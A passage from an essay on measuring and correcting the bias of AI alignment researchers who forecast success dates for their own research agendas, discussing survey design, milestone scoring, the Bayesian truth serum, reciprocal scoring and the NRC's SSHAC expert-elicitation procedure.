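Real answers wouldn't fit the model perfectly, as these numbers do. If each rating had random noise with a standard deviation of 6 years, a three-person survey would measure the gap with a standard error of 4.2 years, so a gap of −6 could easily be due to chance. With ten insiders from each of five agendas, the standard error falls to about 0.9 years. In practice the standard error would be larger, because colleagues who discuss their agenda every day don't make independent errors.

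If some raters think an agenda may never succeed, the funder can ask for the probability of success by a fixed date instead of years, and apply the same model to the log odds. The own-agenda gap then becomes a factor that multiplies the odds. For example, if the other effects imply a probability of 40% and an insider says 60%, the factor is 2.25.

### What a recent survey could have measured

O'Brien and colleagues came close to collecting suitable data in their survey of AI reliability and security research. Respondents chose broad categories that matched their expertise and then saw every area within those categories, so many probably rated their own area and some neighboring ones. But the survey didn't record which areas each person worked on, so the team couldn't compare people's ratings of their own areas with their ratings of others. The team could have asked respondents which areas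 they worked on without asking for names, although in a very small area the answer might have identified someone.

The ratings were also sparse. The 53 respondents gave 546 assessments, about a tenth of what they would have given if everyone had rated all 105 areas. The team left 29 areas out of its ranking because they had too few ratings.

O'Brien and colleagues hoped that having people rate only areas they knew would at least make any bias more uniform. They wanted to rank the areas, and a uniform bias wouldn't change the ranking. But self-selection should inflate ratings most in areas that nobody understands well yet, and even a uniform bias matters to a planner who needs a date.

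All but one of the respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues took this as a strong signal for funders. They may be right, but people who mostly rate their own specialties would probably give this result anyway.

### Separating bias from knowledge

An own-agenda gap, like any difference between insiders and outsiders, doesn't show which group is wrong. In the three-by-three example, the insiders' shorter estimates would be justified if the agendas succeeded after 5, 10 and 15 years, but the whole gap would be bias if they took 11, 16 and 21 years.

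The gap can also overstate the insiders' error, because part of it may come from the pessimism of people who turned the agenda down, as in the first five-agenda example.

Only outcomes can show whether researchers' forecasts for their own agendas reflect knowledge or bias, and the final outcomes may be decades away. A funder can get some of the same information sooner from dated milestones, such as whether another team will replicate a particular result within 18 months. Every participant would forecast the milestones for every agenda.

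Suppose insiders and outsiders forecast 20 milestones, and 10 of them happen. The insiders gave a 90% probability to each of those 10 and 50% to each of the others, for an average of 70%. The outsiders gave 50% to all 20. On average, the insiders were 20 percentage points too optimistic and the outsiders were right.

But the insiders still made much better forecasts. Their Brier score was 0.13, compared with 0.25 for the outsiders, because they could tell which milestones were likely to happen. If the funder subtracts 20 percentage points from every insider forecast, the insiders' score improves to 0.09. In this case the insiders were more biased but also knew more, so the funder should correct their forecasts instead of discarding them.

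Someone outside the agenda should choose the milestones, since insiders could pick ones they had nearly reached. Even then, a correction based on the milestones may not apply to the final date.

### Splitting the gap by cause

Repeating the survey at different times and for different audiences would help show where a gap comes from. The table gives invented results for one group of researchers.

| When and how they answer | Own-agenda gap |
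|---|---|
| In private, before joining an agenda | −4 years |
| In private, a year after joining | −7 years |
| A year after joining, told that funders will see the answers | −9 years |
| A year after joining, told that other alignment researchers will see them | −6 years |

The first row compares people's estimates for the agenda they later joined with their estimates for the ones they didn't. They had no job or reputation to protect yet, so the four-year gap comes mainly from self-selection, or from a correct judgment that the agenda would succeed sooner. A training program for new researchers could collect these estimates before participants choose a supervisor.

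The gap grew by another three years after the researchers joined. Motivated belief could explain this, but so could overfitting or real knowledge gained on the job. Milestones would again help distinguish these explanations.

Comparing private and public answers isolates strategic reporting. In this example, researchers give estimates two years shorter than their private ones when funders are watching and one year longer when their peers are. The added year would be a sign of pessimism signaling. But people who are asked twice may repeat a figure they have already prepared.

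Random assignment avoids that problem because each person answers only once. The organizer tells a random half of the respondents that funders will see the average answer for each agenda, and tells the other half that fellow researchers will. The two halves should have similar beliefs, so a systematic difference in their answers must come from the stated audience. The organizer has to show the results to the audience each group was promised, or respondents won't trust the next survey.

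With five agendas and the same 6-year noise, a survey would need about 350 insiders to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-year difference between the audiences. That is more than six times the number of people who answered O'Brien and colleagues' survey. A funder could survey fewer people by questioning the same researchers repeatedly, or by testing only for large effects.

The survey could also compare people's estimates before and after they leave an agenda. If someone's private estimate was 12 years just before she left and 18 years when asked a year later, losing her stake in the agenda may have removed some motivated belief. She may also have wanted to justify leaving, so people who left over pay or visas would provide the clearest evidence. The survey can use private codes instead of names to link each person's answers over time.

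### Paying for honest probabilities

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that people expect to do best by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a researcher believes that her agenda has a 40% chance of success by year 10. If she reports 40%, her expected penalty is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. If she reports 70%, the expected penalty rises to 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.7² = 0.33.

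Exaggerating therefore raises her expected score by 0.09, the square of the 0.3 by which she misreported. If a funder pays her $1,000 times one minus her score, she expects to lose $90 by exaggerating. But if the higher figure raises her chance of winning a $500,000 grant by one percentage point, it is worth $5,000 to her team.

Larger payments reduce exaggeration but don't eliminate it, because a small exaggeration costs almost nothing. Suppose each percentage point a researcher adds to her estimate is worth $100 to her. If the funder stakes $50,000 on the score, her best choice is to overstate by 10 points, which gains her $1,000 and costs her $500. The funder would have to stake $500,000 to reduce the exaggeration to one point.

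Delay weakens the incentive further. A payment of $1,000 in 20 years is worth about $377 today at 5% interest, and the researcher may doubt that the funder will still exist. Removing the reason to exaggerate is cheaper than paying for accuracy, and a survey could do this by hiding answers from the people who decide on grants. A proper scoring rule also can't correct a sincere error unless the prospect of payment makes the researcher think harder, as it seems to have done for the students who solved anagrams.

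### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

For questions that resolve too late to score, Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Respondents answer a multiple-choice question and also predict what share of people will choose each answer. As Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, explain, an answer earns a high score if it is more common than the group predicted:

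information score = log(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean. A second score rewards people for predicting the shares accurately, and the total score determines who gets a bonus.

The method relies on people's tendency to think that their own opinion is more common than others think it is. Suppose the question is whether an agenda will succeed by 2040. People who think it will succeed expect 40% of respondents to say yes, people who don't expect 15%, and everyone knows what each group will predict. The table shows the information score each person expects, using natural logarithms.

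| What the person believes | Expected score for answering yes | Expected score for answering no |
|---|---|---|
| The agenda will succeed by 2040 | +0.59 | −0.21 |
| It won't | −0.15 | +0.05 |

Both kinds of people expect to score better by telling the truth, even though nobody will know the outcome until 2040.

Prelec and two colleagues tried the method on researchers in a survey published in 2012. They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at major American universities and asked them to report anonymously whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices. Of the 2,155 who responded, some learned that a donation to a charity of their choice would depend on how truthful their answers were, as measured by Prelec's score. For the rest, the donation did not depend on their answers.

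| Practice | Admitted it, ordinary donation | Admitted it, truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Not reporting all of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |

The incentive tended to have the largest effect on practices respondents found hardest to defend. But only the first two differences in the table were statistically significant after a correction for testing ten practices, and nobody could check whether the extra admissions were true. Admitting past behavior also differs from forecasting, since a researcher knows whether she falsified data but can only guess when her agenda will succeed.

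Later tests have had mixed results. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) found in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* that the method made people more honest in tasks such as reporting coin flips, where the experimenters knew roughly what honest answers would look like overall. *Taking a Closer Look at the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022) describes a failed attempt to replicate an earlier success, along with weak evidence that predicting other people's answers can itself change a person's own. A fair comparison group should therefore make the predictions too.

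Neville and Williams tested the truth serum in an experiment with 877 people, who rated how far they agreed with socially undesirable statements. They expected it to produce more agreement, but it produced less. Paying part of the bonus halfway through, to show that the reward was real, didn't significantly help. Perhaps being told that an algorithm would judge their honesty made people more careful about how they came across. If the method can move answers in the wrong direction, a funder can't assume that researchers who change their estimates under it have become more honest.

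Small groups are another problem. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the method to AI models, cites a 2012 example with three respondents in which telling the truth was not the best strategy. Many alignment agendas have only a handful of insiders, so a survey would have to pool insiders across agendas. Even a perfect truth serum would reward honesty rather than accuracy, so it might change Anna's answer but not David's, which he sincerely believed.

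### Predicting other people's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring is a simpler way to reward forecasts without waiting for outcomes. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) suggests dividing good forecasters into independent groups and paying each person for coming close to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and reach a sensible answer, the best strategy is to work out the truth.

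In a June 2021 experiment, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. Some could win $100 for being closest to the actual outcomes, and others for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In a control group, winners were drawn at random.

On a standardized measure of error, where lower is better, people scored against the panel did almost exactly as well as people scored against outcomes. The medians were −0.52 and −0.53, compared with −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole probability distribution, people scored against outcomes did slightly but significantly better.

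But the test was easier than the problem the method is meant to solve. The superforecasters on the panel could win a prize for matching the real outcomes, which were known within four weeks, so they had a reason to predict those outcomes accurately. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this is closer to a related method, proxy scoring, than to having two groups predict each other. On a 20-year question, each group could be scored only against the other's predictions.

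*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) nevertheless proposes reciprocal scoring for long-range questions about threats to humanity. Like questions about alignment agendas, these have no early outcome to score forecasts against.

Shared bias is the main danger. Suppose two groups of insiders predict each other's estimates, and one member privately thinks the agenda will take 20 years. If she expects the other group to say 13, she will score best by saying 13 too. The method would reward her for hiding the disagreement that a funder most needs to hear. Karger and colleagues' remedy is to choose forecasters with strong track records, but that would rule out most people who know an alignment agenda well.

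People also have a reason to ignore information that the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the team will miss it only 0.5% of the time. A team of ten would miss it 35% of the time. The calculation also assumes that members find the fact independently, but facts about an unpublished experiment don't reach outsiders at random. Friends in different groups could also agree on their answers in advance, which would be hard to prevent in a field where many people know each other.

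A funder could use the idea more modestly by asking insiders to predict what outsiders will say about their agenda, then scoring the predictions as soon as the survey closes. If an insider estimates that her agenda will succeed in 13 years and correctly predicts that outsiders will say 22, she knows that others disagree and should be able to explain why. If she predicts that they will say 14, she may never have considered that the people around her all chose the agenda too.

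### Keeping advocates away from the final estimate

Another approach is to let insiders argue for their agenda but have other people produce the estimate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long faced a similar problem in estimating earthquake hazards. In the 1980s, two major studies based on expert judgment produced significantly different estimates of the seismic hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. The NRC and two other sponsors then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), whose procedure gives each expert a defined role.

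NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) describes these roles. The main ones would apply to an alignment agenda roughly as follows.

| Role | What the person does in a SSHAC study | Who might do it for an agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Proponent | Argues for a particular model and defends it against challenges | The agenda's leader |
| Resource expert | Presents data impartially, including its limitations | A researcher who ran or replicated the experiments |
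| Evaluator | Weighs all the models and builds the final probability distribution | Researchers from several agendas and some from none |
| Peer reviewer | Checks that the evaluators considered everything and justified their choices | People with no other part in the study |

Proponents take no part in weighting the models. Evaluators may have developed a model themselves, but they must be willing to criticize it as they would anyone else's. An evaluator can briefly act as a proponent if everyone present knows about the switch. Some who did this revealed weaknesses in their own models or even recommended against using them. The team's leader can remove an evaluator who keeps taking sides.

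The more demanding studies include three workshops. Participants first identify the important issues and data, then hear proponents debate their models, and finally challenge the evaluators' preliminary results. The evaluators should leave out any model they consider indefensible and explain why, instead of giving it a token weight to please its supporters.

The guidelines are also meant to keep evaluators from becoming attached to a number. Early calculations show the hazard only relative to a reference case, so nobody can steer toward a familiar figure. The guidelines advise against documenting preliminary models in detail, because people who have worked hard on a write-up may be reluctant to change it. An alignment panel could similarly discuss what would speed up or slow down an agenda before anyone names a date.

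In alignment, this procedure would give the funder the insiders' knowledge without using their predicted dates. Insiders could still complete the private cross-rating survey, which would let the funder measure the own-agenda gap. The funder could also use the survey to check the evaluators' impartiality. If evaluators who work on rival agendas also have large gaps, they may not be weighing the evidence impartially enough for their role.

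The NRC is more hopeful about impartiality than some of the evidence warrants. According to the guidelines, the most effective way to counter cognitive biases is to make experts aware of them and encourage them to resist. But Montibeller and von Winterfeldt considered overconfidence hard to correct, and the conference authors who saw the acceptance rate still overestimated their chances of acceptance. The workshops and outside challenges probably reduce bias more than the warnings do.

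Evaluators must also attend every workshop and commit a lot of time, which makes sense for a nuclear plant but not for a small research grant. A funder could use a shorter version for its largest decisions, with two or three evaluators and a written exchange with the agenda's leader. The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove that a study has properly represented the range of defensible views. A panel on an alignment agenda would have the same limitation, so it should record forecasts for milestones that the funder can check within a few years.
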